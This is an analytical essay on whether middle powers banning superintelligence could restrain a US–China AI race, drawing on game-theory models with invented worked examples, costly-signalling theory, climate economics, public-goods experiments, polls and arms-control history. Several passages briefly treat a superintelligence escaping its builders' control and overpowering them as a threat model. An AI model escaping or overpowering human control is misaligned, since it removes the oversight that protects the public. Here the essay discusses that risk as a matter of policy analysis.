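The value of C that matters is the one governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues believe it is rising. They cite experts' open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and polls of voters' fears don't measure what a government would sacrifice. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

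Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that restraint can serve a state's interests, but they start from the assumptions of people who want America to race, who hold that ASI would bring decisive military superiority and that governments know this. Under those assumptions, rivals would have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. An ASI that powerful could also defeat the army of the country that built it if it escaped control, and if it didn't, whoever controlled it could overthrow American democracy. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back as long as the other did, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

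In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This result depends on valuing a lone victory far below mutual restraint, which advocates of racing would dispute. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would race. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI but a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains, and it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so racing is the smaller risk.

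*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, with a model in which states race however large the catastrophe might be. In all these models, it matters greatly whether a state makes anyone safer by stopping alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the probability of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%, because the state that pauses sometimes still wins. A government that fears catastrophe enough will accept probable defeat for that reduction in risk. But if the danger is the same whether one state races or both do, stopping alone makes no one safer.

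### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and that more pessimistic assumption. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −50, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one or both race, a catastrophe happens with probability r. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

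A state that races alone expects a payoff of 100(1 − r) − 1,000r, or 100 − 1,100r. This is better than the 0 from mutual restraint only if r is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

If the rival is racing, holding back gives an expected payoff of −50(1 − r) − 1,000r. Racing gives 25(1 − r) − 1,000r, where 25 is the average of the payoffs from winning and losing. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so racing is better by 75(1 − r), however bad the catastrophe would be.

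With r at 8%, a state gains 12 by racing alone, and if its rival races, it does 69 better by racing too than by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and each expects a payoff of −57. With r at 10%, a state loses 10 by racing alone, so each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

A third state's declaration changes none of these payoffs. It matters only if it changes the racers' beliefs, for example by persuading them that r is 10% rather than 8%. Mutual restraint would then be stable, but the racers might still fail to reach it. If r is 10%, a racer should hold back only if it is at least 87% confident that its rival will too, because stopping alone has such a low payoff. If r is 20%, it needs to be only 33% confident. Both governments also have to change their minds. If one still believes that r is 8%, it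 will race, and the other will do better by racing too.

A declaration about the danger therefore has the most influence on governments near the threshold. For a government that values a catastrophe at −10,000, the threshold drops to about 1%, so it would already prefer mutual restraint at 8%. It needs reassurance about its rival rather than another warning about ASI. If China is not yet committed to racing, as Rendall and colleagues believe, Washington is deciding whether to race alone, and a change in its estimate of r could be enough to stop it from racing. They advise the United States to improve safety on its own as well as by agreement.

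Penalties, unlike declarations, change the payoffs. Suppose outsiders impose a penalty of 45 on any state that races, whatever the outcome. Racing alone is then worthwhile only if r is below 5%, so at 8% the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival unless r is above 40%. If r is 8%, the penalty would have to exceed 69, more than two-thirds of the value of winning, to make a state hold back while its rival races. The size of the penalty middle powers could impose depends on what the great powers need from them.

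The penalty must also apply to both racers. If r is 8% and only the United States faces the penalty of 45, China still gains by racing alone, so it races. The United States then does better by racing too and accepting the penalty. A middle power with influence over its ally but not its ally's rival could leave the ally worse off without slowing the race.

### What a ban tells other governments

A declaration can work only by changing what other governments believe, and they have little reason to believe one that carries no penalty if broken. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged after a 1988 climate conference in Toronto to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, but none met the target.

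Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something now, whatever happens later, as when they mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer if they later break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

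Real acts often combine immediate and later costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whether or not war follows, but also makes victory more likely if it does. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff. Closing a laboratory and forbidding anyone to reopen it would also combine both kinds of cost, so other governments should treat it as strong evidence of sincerity, but not proof.

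Foreign governments would learn much less from the same law in New Zealand, which has no laboratory to close. In another invented example, they think a government is equally likely to be determined to resist ASI or indifferent to it. If 90% of determined governments and 80% of indifferent ones would pass a ban that requires them to give up nothing, seeing a government pass one raises the estimated probability that it is determined from 50% to 53%. If 90% of determined governments but only 10% of indifferent ones would close a valuable laboratory, seeing a government do so raises that probability to 90%.

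If Britain closed a laboratory, Washington would learn that Britain sincerely feared ASI, but it would also want to know whether the fear was justified, and the closure wouldn't show that. The closure would be more useful as evidence of resolve if Britain also threatened sanctions, because Washington would then want to know how much economic pain the British government would bear.

A ban may be useful as a commitment even when it is a poor signal. A signal reveals what a government already wants, whereas a commitment changes what it can do or will find worthwhile later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction. Washington might learn almost nothing from New Zealand's ban, but the ban could still stop a company from moving there to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

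A middle power's commitment not to build superintelligence may not last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. The gains from breaking the promise could become enormous once the United States had such AI, and the people in power could change or become more aggressive. A middle power's ban has similar weaknesses. Giving up superintelligence is easy while nobody can build it, but the temptation would grow if better algorithms brought it within a small country's reach. A new parliament could also repeal the ban.

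### What climate economics says about moving first

Economists studied unilateral restraint in environmental policy long before anyone proposed a ban on ASI. In *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991), all countries benefit from lower total pollution, but each pays for its own cuts. If one country cuts more than its own interest requires, further pollution does less damage, so the others have less reason to cut and offset part of its effort. For example, if a country cuts an extra ten tonnes and others respond by emitting four more, total pollution falls by only six.

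Hoel also found that moving first could weaken a country's position in negotiations. Each side compares a proposed agreement with what would happen if talks failed. A country that has promised to cut whatever happens makes failure less harmful to the others, so they have less reason to offer cuts in return. The resulting agreement may be so weak that total emissions are higher than if the country had waited.

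A national ban on AI development could leak in some of the same ways as a national climate policy. *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries* (Greaker, Golombek and Hoel, 2018) describes two kinds of leakage. When some countries burn less fossil fuel, its price falls and others burn more, and polluting companies may move to places with weaker rules. If Britain banned frontier AI development, American laboratories could buy the chips that British ones no longer needed, and researchers could move to California. Leakage would be greatest when chips were scarce, because another buyer would then want almost every chip Britain gave up.

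Hoel's warning about negotiations also applies to any country with something to trade. If Britain closed its frontier research unconditionally, it could no longer offer to do so in exchange for American inspections or access to AI. New Zealand would lose little bargaining power by doing the same.

The analogy fails on one point. In Hoel's model, countries offset each other's restraint because one country's emissions cuts make further cuts less valuable to the others. In the worked example, a racer's restraint makes its rival more willing to hold back whenever r is above about 2.4%, because racing is then more attractive against a racer than against a state that has stopped. An American pause could therefore encourage a Chinese one. Restraint by a country outside the race would not affect the racers' willingness to hold back in this way, because they do not fear losing to it.

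Pollution accumulates, so every tonne a country avoids emitting helps unless someone else emits it instead. But a single ASI could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so closing a laboratory helps only to the extent that it might have built that ASI or helped someone else build it.

Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, offers a more hopeful account of moving first. He assumes that countries face similar costs of cutting pollution but do not know how large those costs are. If one country discovers that its costs are low and has no other way to prove it, it can persuade the others by making large cuts itself. The others then cut more because they infer that their own costs are probably low too, not because the first country set a moral example.

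Britain may be able to send a similar signal because AISI tests frontier models and could learn about dangers before other governments do. Those dangers would matter everywhere, as low costs do in Brandt's model. If Britain could publish convincing test results, it could inform other governments without a ban, so closing a laboratory would be most useful as a signal if secrecy prevented Britain from releasing the evidence. A country that relied only on public reports would have no private knowledge to reveal.

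Brandt also warns that the first country to act is likely to be disappointed. If several governments estimate how others will respond, the most optimistic one has the strongest reason to act first, and it has probably overestimated their response. This resembles the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Greaker and colleagues conclude that developing cleaner technology is the most promising way for a small country to influence others. But this works only if the technology spreads. Norway gave an aluminium manufacturer 1.6 billion kroner to develop a cleaner process, and the company decided to keep it secret so competitors could not copy it.

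The closest equivalent in AI would be inspection equipment that any country could use, because it would make an agreement easier to trust. Safety research is less straightforward. If it reduced r from 10% to 8% in the worked example, each racer would face less danger but once again gain by racing alone. A middle power that wants to encourage restraint therefore has reason to invest in verification as well as safety.

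Greaker and colleagues also consider a moral reason for a country to act even if it does not expect to have influence. It might follow Kant's principle of behaving as it would want everyone to behave, and do its share as if an ideal treaty existed. This principle would not justify every sacrifice. An ideal climate treaty would not require each country to make all its cuts at home, and an ideal ASI treaty might require Britain to help with inspections but require a country without laboratories mainly to prevent developers from moving there.

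### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment lets a state offer restraint without the risk of being the only one to stop. Katzke and Futerman argue that in a trust dilemma, one racer can secure the other's cooperation just by credibly promising to hold back if the other does. They consider a public statement a weak form of commitment, because a state that breaks its word loses only some reputation. They concede that no realistic promise can outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so they rely mainly on verification.

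The worked example shows how conditional promises could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 8%, both racers prefer mutual restraint, worth 0, to a mutual race, worth −57. If each makes a binding promise to stop only if the other stops, neither risks stopping alone. But each would still gain 12 by cheating in secret. If detection would make the rival resume racing, leaving both with −57, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 17%. That threshold would be higher for a government that valued victory more.

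Verification may expose military secrets to inspectors. Katzke and Futerman argue that this problem is smaller for ASI than for AI generally, because a huge training centre is easier to tell apart from ordinary commercial computing than one piece of military software is from another. They acknowledge that this advantage could disappear if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

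The value of a middle power's conditional promise depends heavily on the condition. A promise to ban ASI once the United States and China have done so requires almost no sacrifice and reveals almost nothing about a government's resolve. A promise to act once four other middle powers do is more demanding, because the government might have to keep it. It also protects the country from making the sacrifice alone and leaves it something to offer in negotiations.

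The disadvantage of requiring a minimum number of members is that every country may wait for the others. If ten countries must join before an agreement starts, each may doubt that the other nine will join and decide not to spend political effort on it. A country that acts unconditionally reduces the number still needed, and its draft law may be useful to the rest. Members might also deposit money that they would forfeit for breaking the agreement, as economists have proposed for climate treaties, but a government that doubted it could comply would have little reason to pay in.

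A country can also set different conditions for different measures. One without a laboratory could ban ASI immediately and promise sanctions only if enough others joined. Outsiders could also reserve their penalties for whichever great power broke a mutual pause. In the worked example at r = 8%, a penalty of 45 would turn the gain of 12 from racing alone into a loss of 33. Because only the state that broke the pause would be penalized, the other could race in response without being punished. Outsiders would lose nothing from sanctions they never had to impose, but the racers would have to believe that outsiders were prepared to impose them.

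### What the models leave out

All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker with settled goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American politicians also compete for votes, and that a four-year election cycle can favour choices that harm the country in the long run. A foreign ban could therefore matter by helping or embarrassing American supporters of restraint, even if it didn't change the president's estimate of the danger. The payoffs may also differ within a country. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power implies that an American victory could benefit the people who controlled the ASI while leaving other Americans worse off.

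Companies are missing too, although they build most of the systems. A company might gain great wealth from winning and suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it could race when its government would prefer to stop. It can also move staff and computing between countries, but it depends on customers and investors whom a middle power may be able to influence. Patell and Guest defend the focus on governments by arguing that the United States could buy capabilities from its companies or become more closely involved with them. Rivals may also overestimate those ties. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. Beijing might therefore interpret a British restriction on DeepMind as a change in American capability, even if DeepMind's parent company continued the work elsewhere.

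The players in the model by Roussel and colleagues also choose only once, and they know how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments can watch each other, change course and disagree about the risk. The race might continue after one country built ASI, creating further chances to lose control. More countries might also join it, which Roussel and colleagues expect would make a moratorium harder to sustain. A middle power that stayed out would avoid adding to that problem, but the model has only two players, so it cannot be used to estimate how much this would help. Governments in the model also respond only to their own interests, so none can copy another simply because it admires the example. Researchers have tested that possibility in laboratory experiments.

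## Experiments and surveys on following an example

People often follow someone who contributes first to a shared goal, but they usually match only part of the contribution. They follow much more readily when they think that person knows something they don't. Economists have studied this since the early 2000s in laboratory experiments where one player in a group acts before the others. Surveys provide evidence on whether voters care what foreign governments do.

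### Games in which one player goes first

Most of these experiments use a public-goods game. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007), groups of four played 16 rounds of the game. In each round, every player received 25 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. A selfish player would therefore give nothing, although everyone would be better off if everyone gave everything.

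Groups contributed more when one member went first and the others saw how much that member gave. The effect was larger when the leader could also exclude members from the group. Groups with leaders did much better, but when groups could choose whether to have one, only a minority managed to install a leader.

In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) combined the raw data from 14 experiments of this type. Players gave 38% of their tokens on average in groups without a leader and 51% in groups with one. Leaders gave 60% and their followers 48%. After adjusting for differences between the experiments, they estimated that having a leader raised contributions by about 11 percentage points. Contributions fell over time in both kinds of group, as they usually do in these games. They fell more slowly in groups with a leader, but that difference is no longer statistically significant if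 one of the experiments is left out.

Eichenseer (2023) reviewed the literature in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* and found that leadership produced a significant improvement overall. He estimated that followers contribute about 79% of what the leader does. Results vary considerably, however, and several individual experiments found no clear benefit from leadership.

Leading by example benefits the followers much more than the leader. Suppose four players with 100 tokens each contribute at the average rates that Eisenkopf and Kölpin report, and each token in the pool again pays 0.4 to everyone. Without a leader, each player ends up with about 123 tokens. With one, each follower ends up with 133 and the leader with 122. Eichenseer's review likewise finds that leaders gain less than followers but are usually no worse off than an average player in a group without a leader,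 and that few people volunteer for the role.

A government that takes a stance chooses to lead, whereas most of these experiments pick the leader at random. Rivas and Sutter found that volunteers were much more effective than leaders the experimenters appointed. They also found that having a designated leader contribute last had no benefit, which suggests that followers respond to the leader's example rather than the title.

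### What the leader knows

Followers might copy a leader out of fairness, or because they infer that contributing is worthwhile. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated these motives in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student played 18 rounds in changing pairs. A player could keep 40 pence or contribute, which paid both players the same amount, with 0, 30 and 60 pence equally likely.

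The revealing case is a return of 30 pence, where a contributor loses 10 pence but the pair gains 20 in total. The leader always knew the return. The experimenters varied whether the follower also knew it and whether the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

| Contributions when the return is 30 pence | Only the leader knows the return | Both players know it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, when followers cannot see their choice | 15% | 16% |
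| Leaders, when followers can see it | 75% | 27% |
| Followers, when they cannot see the leader's choice | 29% | 27% |
| Followers, when they can see it | 64% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the return, followers copied a leader's contribution 81% of the time, and total contributions across all returns were about 50% higher than when the leader's choice was hidden. Leaders also earned more, averaging £11.70 instead of £10.10.

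When both players knew the return was 30 pence, followers copied a contribution only a third of the time. Contributing cost 10 pence and gave the leader a one-in-three chance of gaining 30 pence, so the average leader just broke even. Showing followers the leader's choice did not raise total contributions. It made followers less generous, because most leaders kept their money and no follower contributed after seeing a leader refuse. Potters and colleagues conclude that leadership worked mainly by conveying information.

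This is discouraging for a country that wants to lead by moral example alone. If New Zealand based a ban on published research, it would be like a leader in the experiments whose followers already know the return on contributing. Britain can draw on AISI's test results, but the American companies that build the models know more about those models than AISI does, and the US government can ask them. A British ban would therefore be more informative to Canada or Australia than to the United States.

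The experiment also made the inference unusually easy, because a contribution was worth the same to both players. A follower who learned that it was good for the leader learned that it was good for both. But the US government could accept that Britain was right to stop and still believe that the United States, which might win the race, should continue.

### From players to states

Players in these games start with the same number of tokens, draw on the same pool, and usually sit in groups of three or four, so a leader's contribution matters even if no one copies it. A middle power without a frontier laboratory has almost nothing to contribute, so its stance has to work through the example it sets.

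The great powers may also not regard a middle power as a peer. Students in the experiments may feel uncomfortable giving less than another student who faces the same sacrifice. American officials compare themselves with China, and they can easily dismiss a Norwegian ban by pointing out that Norway had no chance of winning the race. Other middle powers have fewer excuses, so the experiments are better evidence that a stance might spread among them than that it would slow the race.

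The effect of leading by example may shrink as the number of countries grows. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that followers matched their leader less closely in larger groups, although leaders in those groups gave more. No group had more than six members, and ten of the 14 experiments took place in Germany, so the results are weak evidence of how dozens of governments would behave. Partial copying could also take a different form in politics, where a government might respond to another country's ban with a non-binding declaration.

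Eichenseer found that leadership is more effective when it comes with rewards or punishments. That would give states with a valuable market or a place in the chip supply chain more influence than states that can only set an example.

### Games about avoiding a catastrophe

Public-goods games reward every contribution, however small. Another set of experiments, originally about climate change, better reflects the fear behind a ban on superintelligence, because players lose most of their money unless the group contributes enough to prevent a disaster.

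Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students each received €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A warning that raised the perceived danger might therefore encourage cooperation, but half the groups failed even at 90% risk.

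Unlike these players, those in an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did not always know exactly how much they had to contribute. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of ten could buy poker chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. When they knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 140 and 160, no group did. When the range was 145–155, 40% did. Barrett and Dannenberg had found earlier that uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do had no such effect.

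This is because a known threshold makes each player's share decisive. In a group of six that needs $120, a player who expects the others to give $20 each should also give $20, because holding back would cause the catastrophe. If the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, one more dollar reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 240. That reduction is worth about 7.5 cents to a player who has $20 left and would lose 90% of it. Free-riding becomes attractive, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

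Hurlstone and colleagues used these amounts in an experiment with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Players also proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, though neither was binding.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
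|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning did not improve a group's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The narrow warning raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement in that chance was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Pledges also became less reliable as uncertainty grew. Groups that knew the threshold roughly kept their promises, while those facing a wide range pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged.

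Nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes superintelligence, and estimates differ by far more than 10%. A treaty could give governments a number to coordinate on by limiting computation, as MIRI proposes, but each government could still believe that the real danger began above that limit. A middle power that developed better ways to measure dangerous capabilities might therefore do more for cooperation than one that only declared its opposition, although these experiments suggest that the measurements would have to be very precise. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that players contribute more when there is a threshold, even an uncertain one, than when damage increases gradually.

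The AI race is also harder than the laboratory games because extra restraint by some countries cannot undo a catastrophe that another one causes. In the games, generous players can make up for a selfish one by contributing more.

One experiment included rich and poor players, so it is the closest of these to relations between middle powers and great powers. Hurlstone and colleagues report that Tavoni and colleagues had a computer make the choices for the first three of ten rounds. It contributed the maximum for three players and nothing for three others, which left the second group richer. When the players took over, the rich still gave much less than the poor, despite the example the poor had set. Groups did far better when players could announce how much they intended to give, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor believed them.

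The poor players had not chosen their sacrifice, so it set a weaker example than a voluntary one would have. Still, the promise that helped most came from the players with the most to contribute. On this evidence, middle powers might achieve more by getting pledges from the United States and China than by making larger sacrifices themselves.

### Whether voters wait for other countries

A government might hesitate to act alone because it expects voters to ask why they should pay when others do not. Researchers have tested this concern on climate policy and found voters less strict about reciprocity than most theories assume. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) examined opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil-fuel use if and only if other countries did the same.

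People were more willing to put pressure on foreign polluters. Many supported economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when a polluter was violating a treaty. If the same pattern held in AI policy, sanctions would be easier to defend at home after a great power had broken an agreement than before it had signed one.

McGrath and Bernauer (2017) reviewed the wider research in *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy and what drives it?* They concluded that people's views depend mainly on their personal outlook and on what a policy would cost, and much less on what other countries do. In two later survey experiments, in China and the United States, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) found that telling people about other countries' failures was unlikely to undermine support for the Paris climate agreement.

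These findings both support and weaken the case for acting alone. If British voters do not insist that others go first, a British government can ban superintelligence without waiting for the United States. But if American voters pay equally little attention to foreign governments, a British ban will not persuade many of them. Voters may also be less tolerant of acting alone on superintelligence than the climate evidence suggests, because most people have a rough idea of what higher energy prices would mean for them, whereas nobody can say what a country would lose by giving up superintelligence.

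Research on the nuclear ban treaty examines the second problem more directly, because smaller states wrote that treaty against the wishes of every nuclear power. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, ran a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans. The American public largely favoured disarmament, but official criticism of the treaty and information about who opposed it both reduced support for it. A great power whose citizens sympathise with a foreign ban can therefore try to weaken that support by criticising the ban, and it has a much larger audience at home than the states that started the ban.

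The same researchers had found firmer support in Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) found that about 75% of respondents wanted their country to join the treaty and about 18% did not. None of the government's arguments produced a majority against joining, but the government still refused to join. A government that believes its security depends on a great power may reject a ban even when most of its citizens support it.

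### Polls on banning superintelligence

Majorities in Britain and the United States tell pollsters that they want strict limits on superintelligence, but the size of the majority depends on which limit the question proposes. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured prohibiting the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. At least a quarter of respondents therefore wanted proof of safety without supporting a prohibition.

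The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines people who oppose ever developing superintelligence with people who would accept it once scientists knew how to control it, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban and cannot be compared directly with the British 60%.

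Both sponsors wanted the public to favour restraint, which is a reason to check whether polls by organisations without a position find the same majority. It would also help to know how many people would still support a ban after hearing that it might lead to job losses, anger the United States or leave China free to continue. In the climate research, cost was one of the main influences on opinion, and a headline question about smarter-than-human AI does not measure how much people would sacrifice for a ban.

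The American result matters most for a middle power that hopes to influence the US government through public opinion. If most Americans already want superintelligence delayed and their government still supports the companies building it, a foreign ban that persuaded a few more Americans would probably change little.

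## Four cases in which smaller states moved first on weapons

Arms control history is more direct evidence of how governments behave than experiments and polls, because smaller states have several times tried to restrain a weapon before the strongest military powers wanted to. Ireland began a campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. New Zealand turned away an American warship in 1985, Canada invited other countries to ban landmines in 1996, and a large group of non-nuclear states adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in 2017. Historians know what the great powers did after each case, but they can only estimate, from those powers' other motives, what they would have done anyway.

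### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Ireland had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of building any when its external affairs minister, Frank Aiken, addressed the UN General Assembly on 19 September 1958. Disarmament talks were stuck, and Aiken argued that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was one practical step in every country's interest. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Ireland* collection treats this speech as the start of his campaign.

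American diplomats opposed the idea at first, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The United States was stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries and did not want a UN resolution to restrict how it shared them. Aiken proposed new resolutions in 1959, 1960 and 1961. As The Irish Times' *Disarmament discussions* explains, the 1961 resolution called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not export weapons or know-how and other states would promise not to make or acquire them. American weapons could stay in Europe as long as Americans kept control of them. The General Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously.

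A treaty took another seven years, mostly because of West Germany. The United States was planning a NATO fleet whose nuclear missiles several allies would help to operate, and the Soviet Union saw this as a way of giving the Germans a bomb. China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave both superpowers a stronger reason to prevent further spread. Once the United States dropped the fleet, the two superpowers agreed on the treaty's central wording. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, records that Ireland was the first to sign.

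Ireland gave up little for the campaign except its diplomats' time. It was neutral, so the United States had no alliance with it to suspend, and O'Driscoll argues in *Ireland* that neutrality was a diplomatic asset.

The superpowers would probably have negotiated something similar without Aiken. Each feared that the other's allies would get the bomb, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. Aiken's influence is easier to see in the agreement's form. *Ireland* describes the 1961 resolution as the direct antecedent of the NPT. The treaty's first two articles have the same structure as the resolution, with one restraining states that have nuclear weapons from passing them on and the other restraining states that do not have them. This is good evidence that a small country can prepare a treaty for great powers to use once they want one.

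The NPT is much weaker evidence that a small country can slow a race between great powers. It mainly restrained countries without the bomb, which was why the superpowers liked it. They promised to negotiate about their own weapons, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. Five countries had nuclear weapons when they signed the treaty or soon after it opened, and The Irish Times' *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time since second* (2025) lists four more since, which is far fewer than Kennedy feared.

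Washington and Beijing might welcome an agreement against superintelligence for the same reason, if it stopped other countries from building ASI but left the two of them free to continue. A middle power that wants to restrain both leaders should therefore be wary if they accept an agreement easily. It would need the agreement to place verifiable obligations on them, unlike the NPT's promise of disarmament talks.

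### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand gave up much more. David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a promise to make the country nuclear-free. Many New Zealanders, perhaps most, also wanted to stay in ANZUS, the alliance with Australia and the United States, according to Te Ara's *Cold War abates*. The two aims conflicted because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not admit some ships and refuse others without guessing what was on board.

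*Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, a hostile Heritage Foundation account from the time, says that Washington cancelled planned visits after the election to avoid provoking Lange. Washington then proposed sending the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered destroyer that it hoped would attract little attention. Lange thought voters would see the ship's arrival as a surrender whatever it carried, and his government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

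Within days, the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand and reduced political contacts, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. Secretary of State George Shultz confirmed that the American security guarantee no longer applied. The United States formally suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in 1986, calling it "a friend, but not an ally", according to the diplomatic oral history project ADST. New Zealand responded by putting the policy into law in 1987.

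The United States did not impose trade sanctions on New Zealand. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* finds that the Reagan administration did not want to punish the country too harshly, and that American intelligence agencies expected the dispute to end if New Zealand reversed its policy. New Zealand's voters re-elected Lange in 1987.

Relations recovered slowly, and New Zealand kept its law throughout. In 2012, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, visited New Zealand and lifted restrictions that had kept its warships out of American bases. In 2016, a destroyer visited New Zealand, the first American warship to do so in more than 30 years.

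The policy had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships, which removed much of the practical reason for the dispute, but he was responding to the collapse of Soviet power. Lange's supporters could reply that he never promised to disarm anyone, and that he succeeded in his aim of keeping nuclear weapons out of New Zealand's harbours.

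Washington worried more about the example New Zealand set than about New Zealand itself. According to Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling*, Shultz argued that one ally putting conditions on the alliance would weaken the unity between the United States and all its security partners. Te Ara adds that American officials feared more important allies, especially Japan, would copy the policy. None did so in the same way. In the late 1980s, Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* called New Zealand the only country to have left an American alliance under pressure from an antinuclear lobby.

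This suggests that the United States has more reason to punish the first ally to ban superintelligence if other countries are likely to follow. A New Zealand ban might attract little retaliation because American companies would lose nothing. The same ban might attract much more if American officials thought that Britain, Japan and South Korea would copy it.

Dependence on American protection could instead explain why nobody copied New Zealand. Japan, with the Soviet Union and China nearby, relied on that protection much more than New Zealand did, so it might not have followed New Zealand even if Washington had ignored Lange. The record does not separate the effect of the punishment from that of Japan's location.

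### Canada and the landmine ban

Anti-personnel landmines mattered less to the great powers than nuclear weapons did. The mines kill and maim civilians long after a war ends, and by the mid-1990s many governments doubted that they were worth keeping. Talks in Geneva ended in May 1996 with only modest new limits, because every participant had to agree. More than 40 states already supported a total ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (2010).

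Canada invited these states to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged them to return in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference* page lists Norway, Austria and South Africa among the governments that wanted a ban, along with countries full of mines, such as Angola and Bosnia.

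Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) summarises three choices that made the process fast: Canada worked closely with campaign groups, assembled small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and bypassed the UN bodies in which one state could block a text. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. It took effect in March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's challenge.

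Canada destroyed 92,551 mines of its own, a modest sacrifice for a country that did not expect an invasion. The treaty's benefits were much larger. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that 32 have cleared every known minefield. These results did not depend on the great powers, because a mine that Croatia removes can no longer injure a Croatian farmer, even if the United States, Russia and China keep theirs.

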